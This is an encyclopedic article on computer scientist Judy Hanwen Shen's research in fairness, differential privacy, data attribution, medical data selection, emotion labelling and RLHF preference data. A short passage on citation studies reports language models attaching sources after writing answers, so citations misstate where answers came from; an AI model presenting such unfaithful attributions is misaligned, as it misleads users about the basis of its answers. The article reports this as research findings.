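# Judy Hanwen Shen: education, research at Stanford and the Anthropic Fellows program

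## Education, early research and the move to Stanford

Judy Hanwen Shen is a computer scientist who studies fairness and privacy in machine learning, the data people supply to train AI systems, and how those systems affect their users. Shen worked at the MIT Media Lab, did research at Stanford University and took part in the Anthropic Fellows program. In the program, the AI company Anthropic funds and mentors researchers who work full-time for several months. While there, Shen and Alex Tamkin wrote a 2026 paper on a randomized experiment that tested how AI assistance affects learning to program.

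The dates of Shen's career come mostly from affiliation lines on papers, a master's thesis and lists of publications. These are fairly good evidence of where Shen studied and worked, and with whom, but they offer little evidence of job titles. They can also lag, since a paper can appear a year or more after its author has left the institution it lists.

### Toronto and the Reddit classifier

Shen's earliest documented affiliation is with the University of Toronto, listed in *Detecting Anxiety through Reddit* (Shen and Rudzicz, 2017). The paper describes a program that picks out posts about anxiety, which Shen and Rudzicz presented in August 2017 at a Vancouver workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. It lists Frank Rudzicz at both the university and the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute. The paper doesn't mention a degree, and the institution, subject and year of Shen's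 first degree are unconfirmed, though Toronto is the obvious guess.

Earlier attempts to detect mental illness in social media had mostly looked for depression in tweets. Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, allowed much longer posts. Over three months, Shen and Rudzicz collected 22,808 Reddit posts, of which 9,971 came from four anxiety forums, chiefly r/anxiety, and 12,837 from a mix of other forums. People on anxiety forums write overwhelmingly in the first person, so the researchers chose comparison forums that also had many personal stories, such as r/relationships, r/parenting and r/talesfromtechsupport.

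The program turned each post into numbers in several ways. It represented each post by the average position of its words in Word2vec, a method that places words with similar contexts near each other in a space, used here with 300 dimensions. A topic model scored the post against 20 recurring themes. Simple language models estimated how probable its words and word pairs were in four bodies of text. LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories, supplied a baseline. The authors then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the two groups and tested them by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the posts, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has been tested.

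Word2vec and the word probabilities each reached 91% accuracy alone, while LIWC alone reached at most 85%. Adding LIWC to either of the first two, with a small neural network as the classifier, raised accuracy to 98%. For comparison, a program that always answered "not anxiety" would have been right 56% of the time.

The 98% figure reflects how well the program distinguished posts on anxiety forums from posts on other forums, not how well it identified people with anxiety disorders. The label on each post was the forum it came from. Nobody had diagnosed the writers, so a person with a severe anxiety disorder who asked r/legaladvice about a lease would have counted as a control. Posts on the anxiety forums also often mentioned anxiety directly. "Anxiety", "panic" and "anxious" were among the frequent words that set them apart, and the anxiety category was the most informative in the LIWC dictionary.

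Shen and Rudzicz had screening in mind, because most American counties were badly short of psychiatrists and other mental health professionals. Screening is harder because false flags can outnumber correct ones when few posts concern anxiety. If the program erred on 2% of posts of either kind, and one post in a hundred on a general site concerned anxiety, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 198, so about two flags in three would be false. The method's accuracy also depended on the source of its word vectors. When Shen and Rudzicz built them from 100,000 tweets instead of Reddit posts, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 91% to 81%. They asked for follow-up work with larger data sets tied to diagnostic criteria, assessments or health records. Pretrained language models have since displaced this kind of hand-assembled feature set.

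### The MIT Media Lab and TuringBox

By 2018 Shen was publishing with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT Media Lab's page for *TuringBox*, a project of its Scalable Cooperation group, lists Shen as a former research assistant. It also lists Iyad Rahwan, then an associate professor of media arts and sciences. The page is undated, but Epstein, Payne, Shen and colleagues set out the idea in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* in March 2018. A three-page demonstration paper, *TuringBox* (2018), followed at an international AI conference in July.

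The gap in the March paper's title is between the number of AI systems and the number of studies of how they behave. New systems were appearing faster than anyone examined them, and social scientists, who were the best trained to run behavioral experiments, mostly lacked the means to run them on software. MIT Media Lab described TuringBox as a platform to make such work easier for them.

The design was a two-sided market. Contributors would upload algorithms, their own or existing ones, to benchmark them for performance, fairness or other qualities and to earn a reputation. Examiners would post tasks that probed how the algorithms behaved. For instance, an examiner might submit pairs of sentences that differ only in a person's name and check whether several sentiment-detection programs score both sentences in each pair alike. Because many algorithms would be in one place, the examiner could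 compare a whole class of them on the same task.

A company with an embarrassing algorithm has little reason to upload it. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* offers a partial answer by also letting contributors supply software that queries a system on its owner's servers, so an outsider could test a commercial product without having its code. The examiner would still depend on whatever access the owner allows, and the owner could change the system between tests. The paper uses the verbs "envision" and "anticipate", and TuringBox is best read as a 2018 proposal with a demonstration, which doesn't show that such a market would attract sellers.

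Shen's other work from these years included a 2018 workshop paper on stylistic bias in sentiment analysis and a study of how people use word associations in simple language games. She also wrote a 2019 paper with Jessica Van Brummelen and Evan Patton on relating AI to computational thinking through block-based coding, in which learners snap commands together on a screen.

Shen received a master of science from MIT's Program in Media Arts and Sciences in 2019. The thesis, *Affective computing and crowdsourcing* (2019), was on how people label emotions. Rosalind Picard, who works on computing and emotion, advised it. Picard also co-wrote Shen's MIT studies of dialogue systems and *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels* (2019), which lists all three authors as affiliated with MIT.

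### Privacy research and the set union problem

dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists on its *Judy Hanwen Shen* page a February 2020 preprint with a different set of collaborators. *Differentially Private Set Union* is by Sivakanth Gopi, Pankaj Gulhane, Janardhan Kulkarni, Shen, Milad Shokouhi and Sergey Yekhanin. A conference version followed in 2020 and a journal version in 2021. Gopi, Kulkarni and Yekhanin were researchers at Microsoft, which suggests that Shen held a post there after MIT, but a shared byline does not prove it, and the bibliography gives no employer or job title. The order of names does not show who did what, because it is alphabetical, as is usual in theoretical computer science.

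Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a computation's output changes little when one person's data enters or leaves the input. Take two databases D and D′ that differ in a single user's data. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how far one person can shift the odds of any result, to a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The number δ is a small extra allowance, which designers usually set far below one divided by the number of users.

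In the set union problem, each user has a set of items. The algorithm must publish as many of those items as it can within the guarantee, and no others. A company faces this problem when it wants to learn new words and phrases from its customers' messages to improve the suggestions on a phone keyboard.

The naive solution of publishing everything can reveal private information even without account names, because an item itself can identify a person. If only one of 10,000 people has typed "Lindqvist biopsy" in their messages, the phrase still goes on the list, and any reader who knows a Lindqvist learns something medical.

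Differential privacy all but forbids this, and the reason takes only a line. Without that user's data the phrase cannot appear, so its probability is zero. With the data it can therefore appear with probability at most e^ε × 0 + δ, which is δ. Removing holders one at a time extends the argument to an item that k people hold, whose probability of publication is at most

δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

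At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, a phrase that ten people share has at most about a 1.3% chance of being published. If δ were zero, that chance would be zero however many people shared the phrase, and the algorithm could publish nothing. Any such algorithm must therefore lose some rare phrases, and the research question is how many of the more common ones it can keep.

Earlier methods had each user contribute a limited number of items. The algorithm counted the contributions, added random noise to each count, and published the items whose noisy counts passed a threshold. The limit kept a prolific writer from changing thousands of counts. But the method was wasteful because users kept adding weight to common words that were already far above the threshold.

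Gopi, Shen and their colleagues let each user's contribution depend on the counts so far. A toy case, leaving out the noise, shows the gain. Twelve users have one unit of weight each, and an item needs five units. All twelve hold "weather" and six of them also hold "ferry". If those six split their weight evenly, "weather" ends with nine units and "ferry" with three, and only "weather" gets out. Now let the six who hold only "weather" go first. They bring it to the threshold by themselves, the other six can give everything to "ferry", and both words get out. (The order matters. If the ferry users go first and split evenly, "ferry" is stuck at three again.)

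Privacy is harder to prove for this scheme. Removing one person changes the running counts, which changes what the next person contributes, and the difference could grow with each later person. The authors showed that one person's influence stays within that person's original budget if the rule for spending weight is *contractive*, meaning that when the same user updates two sets of counts, the sets end up no further apart than they started. Noise of a fixed size can then mask that influence. They built two algorithms on this principle, one with Laplace noise and one with Gaussian noise, and in their experiments both released substantially more items than the earlier methods.

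Two more privacy papers, both with Kulkarni, came out in 2021. One was about training neural networks privately. The standard method limits each training example's influence on the model before adding noise, but measuring that influence exactly for every example is slow and uses a lot of memory. The paper replaced the exact measurements with quick estimates from random projections. The other paper added differential privacy to explainable boosting machines, models that add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can inspect and correct the curves.

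### Stanford

Shen's published work with Stanford researchers dates from 2022, with a paper on choosing representative groups of people, written with Monika Henzinger, Charlotte Peale and the Stanford computer scientist Omer Reingold. By June 2024 dblp listed two further conference papers with Reingold and one with Carlos Guestrin, also a Stanford professor. Repeated co-authorship could reflect either an advising relationship or collaboration between colleagues, and it is unconfirmed whether Reingold or Guestrin advised Shen's doctorate. The doctorate's start and end dates and thesis are also unconfirmed.

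Publication dates don't show when Shen arrived at Stanford, either. A paper on labor markets with Rahwan, from Shen's time at the Media Lab, came out as a preprint in April 2022, a month before the first one with Reingold. A 2023 study of private image classification, with researchers at Google DeepMind, may reflect an internship, though the byline is the only evidence. Shen's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, includes two collections of English chatbot prompts, each with several hundred thousand entries, that Shen last updated in November 2024.

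Much of Shen's work with Reingold is on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and of how to define and measure this. Fairness is hard to define because reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly and approved exactly the people who would repay, it would make no mistakes in either group, but it would approve 60% of one and 30% of the other. If fairness means equal approval rates, the lender could approve 45 from each group, but it would then have to refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not. Better predictions can't remove this conflict, because the lender in the example already predicts repayment perfectly.

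Both of those standards compare groups. In 2012 Reingold and four co-authors had proposed one for individuals, under which similar people should receive similar treatment. It requires a measure of how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and their chances of approval may differ by no more than that measure. This prevents a lender from satisfying the group averages by picking badly within one group. But somebody has to supply the measure, and people who disagree about fairness will probably disagree about it too.

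## Formal work on fairness and attribution

Most of Shen's formal papers from Stanford start from a contested judgment, such as which groups matter or how much each group gains from a decision, and work out what an algorithm can guarantee given that judgment. The papers do not try to settle disagreements over the judgments themselves.

### Choosing a representative cohort

*Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) studies a selection rule called leximax, short for lexicographic maximum. Suppose a city is picking a panel from volunteers, and several groups of residents have a stake in who sits on it. Leximax avoids two problems that other rules can cause. Choosing the panel with the highest total benefit may leave a small group with nothing, while requiring equal benefits may limit every group to the low benefit of one that no available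 panel would serve well.

The rule lists the groups' benefits under each option from lowest to highest, then compares the lists entry by entry. At the first entry where two lists differ, the option with the higher number wins. Suppose one panel gives three groups benefits of 3, 7 and 8, and another gives them 3, 6 and 12. The lowest benefit is 3 in both, so the second entry decides, and the first panel wins because 7 is higher than 6, even though the second panel has the larger total, 21 against 18. A panel that gave every group 4 would beat both because its lowest benefit is higher.

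The authors proved that leximax amounts to a condition on trade-offs: an option is leximax exactly when every alternative that raises one entry in the list lowers an earlier one. Roughly, nobody can gain except at the expense of someone worse off. (Only roughly, because the entries are positions in the list, and different groups may hold them under different options.)

A problem with leximax is that tiny differences can determine which option it picks. If one option gives two groups benefits of 0 and 1, and another gives each of them 0.01, leximax picks the second, so one group gives up 0.99 for the other to gain 0.01. An error of 0.01 in the estimates could reverse the choice, and it seems unlikely that anyone can measure how well a panel represents a group to two decimal places.

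An approximate version should ignore such small differences, but it is surprisingly hard to define. One natural attempt is to disregard small changes on both sides. It rejects an option if some alternative raises an entry by more than, say, 0.02 without lowering any earlier entry by more than 0.02. Henzinger and colleagues constructed a case that defeats this rule. With a threshold of 0.02, their four options for two groups are

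(0, 0.62), (0.01, 0.58), (0.02, 0.54) and (0.03, 0.50).

The rule rejects the last option because the third gives the better-off group 0.04 more and the worse-off group only 0.01 less. For the same reason, it rejects the third in favor of the second and the second in favor of the first. But it also rejects the first, because the last option gives the worse-off group 0.03 more and there is no earlier entry to lower. The rule therefore rejects all four options, because it treats each loss of 0.01 as too small to count but not their total of 0.03.

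The definition that works ignores small increases but not small decreases. An option passes if every alternative that raises some entry by more than a margin ε also lowers an earlier entry by any amount. At least one option always passes. The authors proved this definition equivalent to a step-by-step procedure that starts with the worst-off position and at each step keeps the options within some distance of the best one remaining. That distance can be anything up to ε and can change from step to step.

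This definition permits both options in the 0.01 example. The paper also proposes a version that sets the distance to exactly ε at every step, to choose between them. With ε at 0.05, both options pass the first step, but only the one with benefits of 0 and 1 passes the second. Someone still has to choose ε, and in this example whether a group gets nothing depends on that choice.

To compute a solution, the authors assumed that each group puts a value between 0 and 1 on each candidate and that a panel's benefit to a group is the sum of its members' values. This ignores diminishing returns, so a tenth nurse on the panel adds as much benefit for a group as an equally valued first one. Their algorithm finds a probability of selection for each candidate in time polynomial in the numbers of candidates and groups, and a random draw then picks the panel. Finding the best fixed panel is NP-hard, so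 no polynomial-time method for it is known.

The leximax guarantee covers expected benefits, so a group can get less than that in a particular draw, but this risk is also bounded. If the draw picks about 50 of 100 candidates and a group expects a benefit of 25, the group gets at least half of that in more than 95% of draws. dblp also lists a 2023 paper on proportional representation in advertising campaigns, which Peale, Reingold and Shen wrote with Inbal Livni Navon.

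### Keeping bad data from spreading

Errors in one group's data can also worsen a model's predictions about other people. For example, if some people answer a survey inaccurately, a model trained on all the answers may make worse predictions about those who answered truthfully. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) looked for learning algorithms that let predictions about a group worsen only in proportion to the corruption of that group's own data.

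Ordinary methods can fail this test badly. For example, suppose a learner can only predict 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone, and picks whichever makes fewer errors. If the data has 5,001 ones and 4,999 zeros, it predicts 1. Changing two of the ones to zeros makes it predict 0 for every member of every group, although the other 9,998 records are unchanged.

Let p be the predictor that an algorithm learns from n clean records, and p′ the one it learns from a corrupted version. For every group C on a list fixed in advance, multigroup robustness requires that

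|E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ L + M + ε.

The left side is the change in the average prediction, counting only members of C. L is the change in the number of positive labels in C, divided by n, and M is the number of records added to C or deleted from it, also divided by n. The requirement must hold with high probability over the original sample of people. If none of the group's records have changed, L and M are zero and only the small allowance ε remains.

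For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 1,000 of them from one group, and someone changes 50 of that group's labels from 0 to 1. L is then 0.005. Because the group is a tenth of the population, its average prediction can move by up to 0.05 plus ten times ε. Small groups get the weakest protection. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, an ε of 0.001 permits a shift of 0.1 even with no corruption in the group. The guarantee also covers only averages, so two members' predictions could swap without violating it.

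An algorithm that gives the same predictions whatever its data is perfectly robust but useless. Training a separate model for each group works for a few groups that do not overlap, but it becomes impractical with many overlapping ones, and each model learns nothing from data outside its group. Hu and colleagues instead used multiaccuracy, an existing fairness standard that requires a predictor's errors to average nearly zero within every listed group.

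Requiring the average prediction for a group to match the average label in that group's data provides robustness because changes to other groups' data then cannot move that average prediction far. This argument applies to the people in the sample. Extending it to the whole population relies on an assumption of uniform convergence, which means that sample averages lie close to population averages for every listed group and every predictor the algorithm might produce.

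Their algorithm starts with any trained predictor and looks for a group whose predictions are too high or too low on average. It shifts all of that group's predictions by ε in the right direction, keeps them between 0 and 1, and looks again. Correcting one group can make the predictions for an overlapping group worse, so the process may take many rounds. But each round lowers the average squared error on the data by at least ε², so the process ends after at most 1/ε² rounds.

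The paper also proves a partial converse. Under mild conditions, any robust algorithm that gets the overall average right must be multiaccurate, so relying on a fairness standard was more or less unavoidable.

In experiments on American census data, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Changing labels for White men from 0 to 1 increased an ordinary logistic regression's average errors for White women and for Black men and women, whose data had not changed. The corrected version kept those errors low with similar accuracy. It also withstood an attack that targeted White women by adding only records of White men. The proofs and experiments cover yes-or-no labels, and the guarantee does not extend to groups left off the list.

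### Two meanings of attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) combines two meanings of "attribution" in one framework. Researchers who built citation tools used the word for finding a page that backs up a model's answer, while those who studied training used it for finding the data that led the model to give that answer. Worledge and Shen contributed equally, and their co-authors were Nicole Meister, Caleb Winston and Carlos Guestrin.

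Some users need both, such as a lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a language model. The lawyer has to check the contract against local law, which may have changed since the model was trained, and may also want to know whether a clause came from another state's contracts.

The framework has six components: the input, the output, the model, the attributable unit, the attribution domain and the evaluator. In the authors' running example the input is "What is the diameter of the moon?" and the output is "3,475 kilometers". An attributable unit z is a stretch of output that needs a source. Here it is the whole answer, but in a longer answer each clause could be a unit, and Z is the set of all of them. The attribution domain D is the collection of documents that may serve as sources. The evaluator v scores how well a source s fits a unit z. With a cutoff α, the attributions are

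A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α},

or every pair of a unit and a source that scores at least α.

Corroborative attribution means pointing to a source that supports what the model said, whether or not the model was trained on it. D can be any collection of sources, and v compares a source's content with the answer. If the model gives the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers", an astronomy page with the sentence "The Moon is 3,475 km across" passes if v accepts a paraphrase and fails if v requires the exact wording. Because this comparison doesn't involve the model, a cited page does not explain why the model gave its answer. The page would support the answer equally well if the model had guessed.

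Contributive attribution identifies the training data that influenced the model's output. D is now the training data, and v depends on how the model would differ if it had never seen s. Existing methods mostly estimated the change in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the answer. Worledge and colleagues proposed comparing the answers themselves. If the model without s would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", then s contributed, because that answer no longer implies the original. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", s did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. If the test were exact wording, s would count as contributing in both cases.

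A document can influence a model's answer without supporting it. If the question is about the Moon, the document might never mention the Moon and only have taught the model to answer such questions with a number and a unit. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied a model with 8 billion parameters and a training text of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Keyword search was better at finding passages that contained a given fact, while a method based on gradients, which indicate how each passage would adjust the model, was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact. Many of the passages found by the gradient method only reinforced common names or types of relation. The passages that influenced the model and those that contained the fact overlapped more in larger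 models with more training.

Nobody can retrain a model of that size once for every document, so Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on a passage and measured the effect. This tests adding a document, whereas the framework concerns removing one, and the two effects could differ greatly for common facts. If a thousand training pages give the Moon's diameter, removing any one of them probably changes nothing. Comparing the model's answers with and without each page would then attribute the fact to none of them, although the model learned it from them together. Worledge and colleagues doubted that a single document's influence would be noticeable at this scale and suggested studying groups of documents.

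The framework looks most dated in its choice of domains, because the 2023 definition limits contributive attribution to training data and leaves the prompt for later work. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a page in the prompt can both support an answer and cause it. Usage has since changed, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "contributive attribution" for the question of whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory.

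The idea behind the evaluator works well for prompts, though, because removing a page from a prompt requires no retraining. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses this kind of removal test. When a user suggests an answer and the model agrees, its agreement adds evidence only if the model would have given that answer without the suggestion.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four methods that score passages in a prompt by their effect on the answer. A passage that supports the answer can score close to zero when the model can already answer without it. A low score may therefore mean that the passage is either irrelevant or redundant, and the methods could not reliably distinguish the two.

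Research on citations gives the framework stronger support. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), researchers took a statement that a model had already made with a citation and added it to another document in the prompt. When that document was relevant but previously uncited, the model cited it in 57% of cases. Such a citation is correct in the corroborative sense, since the document contains the statement, but it is poor evidence of where the answer came from. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimated that, on questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful, meaning the model wrote its answer first and attached a source afterwards. Training that rewarded correct answers did not lower the rate.

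A later survey, *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), instead divides the field by D, separating tracing to training data from tracing to external data. Its formula for tracing a finished answer measures influence in both cases, so it does not test whether a source supports the answer. Keeping v separate from D, as Worledge and colleagues did, makes that omission easy to see.

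The framework does not determine which v to use, and the choice can be self-serving. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's data. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues propose that writers, users, publishers and AI companies negotiate the criteria for each use. They also point out that commercial services do not disclose their training data. Without D, an outsider cannot compute a contributive attribution.

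### Fairness without a fixed context

The proposal in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also centers on disclosure. Fairness researchers broadly agree that what counts as fair depends on context. A lender knows who is applying, what they are applying for, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. A company that releases a general-purpose model knows little of this, because other companies will use the model for purposes it has not foreseen. Raman, Shen and colleagues therefore prescribe who should gather what information, rather than outcomes such as a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates. People who know the context can then act on that information later.

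Removing bias from the model before release may also remove useful abilities. A model that cannot produce racist language, for example, may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of some races from buying a home. Researchers also know too little about how bias in a general model carries over into the products that other companies build on it.

The proposal gives model providers and deployers different responsibilities. Providers, which make models available to others, should study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose which companies use their models. If employers, landlords and banks all rely on one model, the same flaw can count against a person in each of their decisions, and none of them would see the pattern alone. Deployers, which build models into products or use them internally, should disclose which social groups their users belong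 to, how the product personalizes its answers, and what people use it for.

Deployers should also test for harm beyond the model itself. Speech recognition makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a benchmark can detect this before release. If a court relies on the transcripts, those errors can affect judgments and, over time, widen inequalities in access to justice. Detecting these effects requires monitoring after release with real data, preferably by outsiders. Outside auditors often lack access to the systems, a problem that TuringBox would also have faced.

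The paper acknowledges serious drawbacks. Records of users' group membership could expose noncitizens or queer people to surveillance, so it suggests collecting as little of this data as possible and giving only auditors and agencies access. Paperwork burdens small companies most, so the paper calls for duties that grow with the possible harm and with a company's resources. It also concedes that transparency does not guarantee accountability if the people affected have no means of redress.

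For now, they do not ask providers to disclose pretraining data, partly because companies consider it proprietary and partly because nobody can yet interpret it well enough. That is defensible for fairness, but it leaves outsiders without the data that contributive attribution needs.

The harder problem is choosing a standard of fairness. Once a bank uses a general model to decide on loans, the context is known, but accurate lending still conflicts with equal approval rates. The bank would learn from disclosure and testing how far apart the groups are, but it or its regulator would still have to decide which standard to apply.

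## Studies of data, labels and human judgment

Shen has studied the choice of training data and how people decide when to trust a model's predictions, mostly through experiments and once through records of what people asked chatbots. A bank, for example, faces both problems even after it has settled on a standard of fairness.

### Adding data from other hospitals

A hospital may have only a couple of thousand records of its own for predicting which intensive care patients will die. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), Shen (the first author), Raji and Chen tested whether adding records from other hospitals improves these predictions. They used a database of about 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals, chose the twelve hospitals with the most usable records, and drew 1,500 records for training and 400 for testing from each. They trained over 28,000 logistic regressions,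 tree-based models and small neural networks, counting repeats.

The main score was AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01.

Adding records makes a model's estimates more stable, but if the added patients differ from those the model will serve, the training data becomes less representative. Suppose a hospital's own 1,500 records are at distance 0 from its future patients, and it adds 4,500 records from hospitals at distance 0.2. The average distance, weighted by number of records, is 0.15, and for the family of distance measures in the paper, the combined data can be no further away than that. The authors proved a condition under which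 a new source moves the data further from the people the model will serve. This raises a theoretical upper limit on the model's error but not necessarily the error itself, so only experiments could show whether the model actually gets worse.

Trying every combination of hospitals takes too long (there are 165 ways to pick three from eleven), so the authors instead trained a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the home hospital's. For each of the candidate's records, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from the candidate, and the average of these probabilities is the candidate's score. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals' records look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

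Higher scores were associated with larger losses of AUC when a model from one hospital made predictions at another. The correlation was weak (−0.30), accounting for about 9% of the variation, but differences in the patients' age, sex, race or death rates showed no significant correlation.

The score was still useful for choosing which hospitals' data to add. At one hospital, a logistic regression trained on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826, even though the training set was larger. (The paper's text says "worst three" for both, evidently by mistake.) Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left the AUC at 0.842.

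Shen and colleagues tried this three-hospital test at only two hospitals, and at one of them even the most distant trio slightly helped the neural network. Results for subgroups were erratic. Adding the closest trio raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital and lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at the other. They suspected small samples, and in a group of twelve patients, three predictions would change accuracy by that much. The results therefore give some support for using the score to guide overall performance, but none for using it to protect small groups. Multigroup robustness would not obviously help either, because it limits the damage from corrupted records, and the records added here may be accurate.

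### Private training on medical images

Hospitals may also hesitate to share a model if it could reveal its training data. Differential privacy limits that risk, but earlier research suggested that it made models less accurate and widened the gaps between groups. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that neither effect had to be large. Shen is the third of nine authors and one of three who contributed equally.

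They first trained a model on public images of everyday objects, then adapted it to 224,000 chest X-rays using differential privacy. Its AUC was 89.24% with privacy at ε = 8 and 89.97% without. At the stricter ε = 1, it fell to 86.34%. On a second set of X-rays, they compared results by age, sex and race across 20 training runs. The gaps between groups were no larger on average for the private model than for the non-private one, though the comparison was noisier for small groups.

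An ε of 8 is a loose guarantee because it lets one person's data change the odds of a result by a factor of nearly 3,000. Berrada and colleagues describe it more reassuringly, saying that an attacker with at least 18 possible people to choose from cannot reliably identify which of them was in the data. The guarantee does not cover the images from the first stage of training, so those have to be safe to expose.

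### Labels and reactions

Shen's earlier work at MIT dealt with data produced by human judgment. In the 2019 study of emotion labels, Shen, the first author, and two coauthors examined whether the faces a labeler has just seen affect the next label. Priming would make the label more like the preceding faces, while the gambler's fallacy would make it less like them, because a labeler who has just seen several happy faces might expect a sad one.

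Shen and colleagues generated faces that ranged from sad or angry to happy and had online workers rate them on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 49 people each rated 80 faces. Their agreement was 0.250 when everyone saw the faces in the same order and 0.219 when the order varied, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second experiment used ten shuffled orders. In four of them, ratings of neutral faces rose significantly with the number of happy faces shown just before them. The other six showed no significant pattern.

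In the third and best-controlled experiment, some people saw a neutral face after two to four happy faces, and others saw the same face after sad or angry ones. Between 50% and 58% of the faces got a higher average rating after happy faces, and 31% to 43% got a lower one. These results lean slightly toward priming, but with about ten ratings per condition, the difference was not significant for any single face.

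Later research found a similar effect in speech, where emotionally extreme sentences shifted the ratings of later sentences toward the same extreme. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) introduced a way to detect the affected data points, and models misclassified significantly fewer examples when they used sequences without those points.

People's replies to a chatbot also show what they think of it. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Natasha Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used such replies to train chatbots. They put over 40 chatbots online, recorded about 46,000 exchanges, and rewarded new chatbots for things like laughter or positive sentiment in the user's reply. Shen is second of eight authors and contributed equally with Jaques.

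The new chatbots learned only from the recordings, so that users could not teach a live system to be abusive. The drawback is that a chatbot trained this way can greatly overestimate the value of a reply that does not appear in the recordings. One chatbot rewarded for asking questions produced "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, the researchers penalized wording to which an ordinary language model assigned a low probability, and used the lowest of several estimates of future reward.

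Eighty people then chatted with the resulting chatbots and rated them on a scale with a maximum total of 35 points. The best version of the new method scored 12.2, compared with 10.2 for the strongest earlier method of learning from recordings. But a chatbot with no such training scored 16.0. The researchers suspected that the trained chatbots repeated themselves too much, and a chatbot rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.5.

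Jaques and colleagues also concluded that users' reactions were a better signal than the site's voting buttons, which few people used often enough, but their ratings don't really support this. Chatbots trained on votes scored 14.5, compared with 14.4 for those trained on users' sentiment and 14.3 for those trained on laughter, each with a margin of error of about 2. The scores are mainly of historical interest because these chatbots were all far weaker than current ones.

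### Comparing preference data

Developers have since relied heavily on explicit choices, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, and their choices form the preference data. Developers use this data to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty when the chatbot's language differs from the original model's, much like the one in the 2020 study.

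The standard formula turns two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance of being chosen, as do scores of 7 and 6.

By 2024 there were many public sets of preference data but hardly any methods for comparing them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed three measures: how much a model gains from more of the data, how well it withstands wrong labels, and how different the two answers in each pair are. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, then tested each model on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate chat, reasoning and safety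 tasks. Shen, the first author, did the work during an internship at Apple.

A dataset's size did not reliably predict its quality. Training on more examples from a dataset usually improved accuracy on that dataset, though larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. The best dataset depended on the task: UltraFeedback for chat, Anthropic's HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The datasets also differed in redundancy. Training on only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, while PKU-SafeRLHF required at least half.

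To test the effect of wrong labels, Shen and her coauthors swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. With 30% swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their full accuracy on the same dataset. If 90% of people prefer answer A, it is still the chosen answer in 66% of the records after the swaps (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so the model becomes less sure but still ranks A first. The predicted probabilities did move toward 50% as more labels were swapped.

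The percentages overstate how robust the models were. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so a model with a full accuracy of 70% would retain 71% of it by guessing at random. Retaining 79% may be little better than that.

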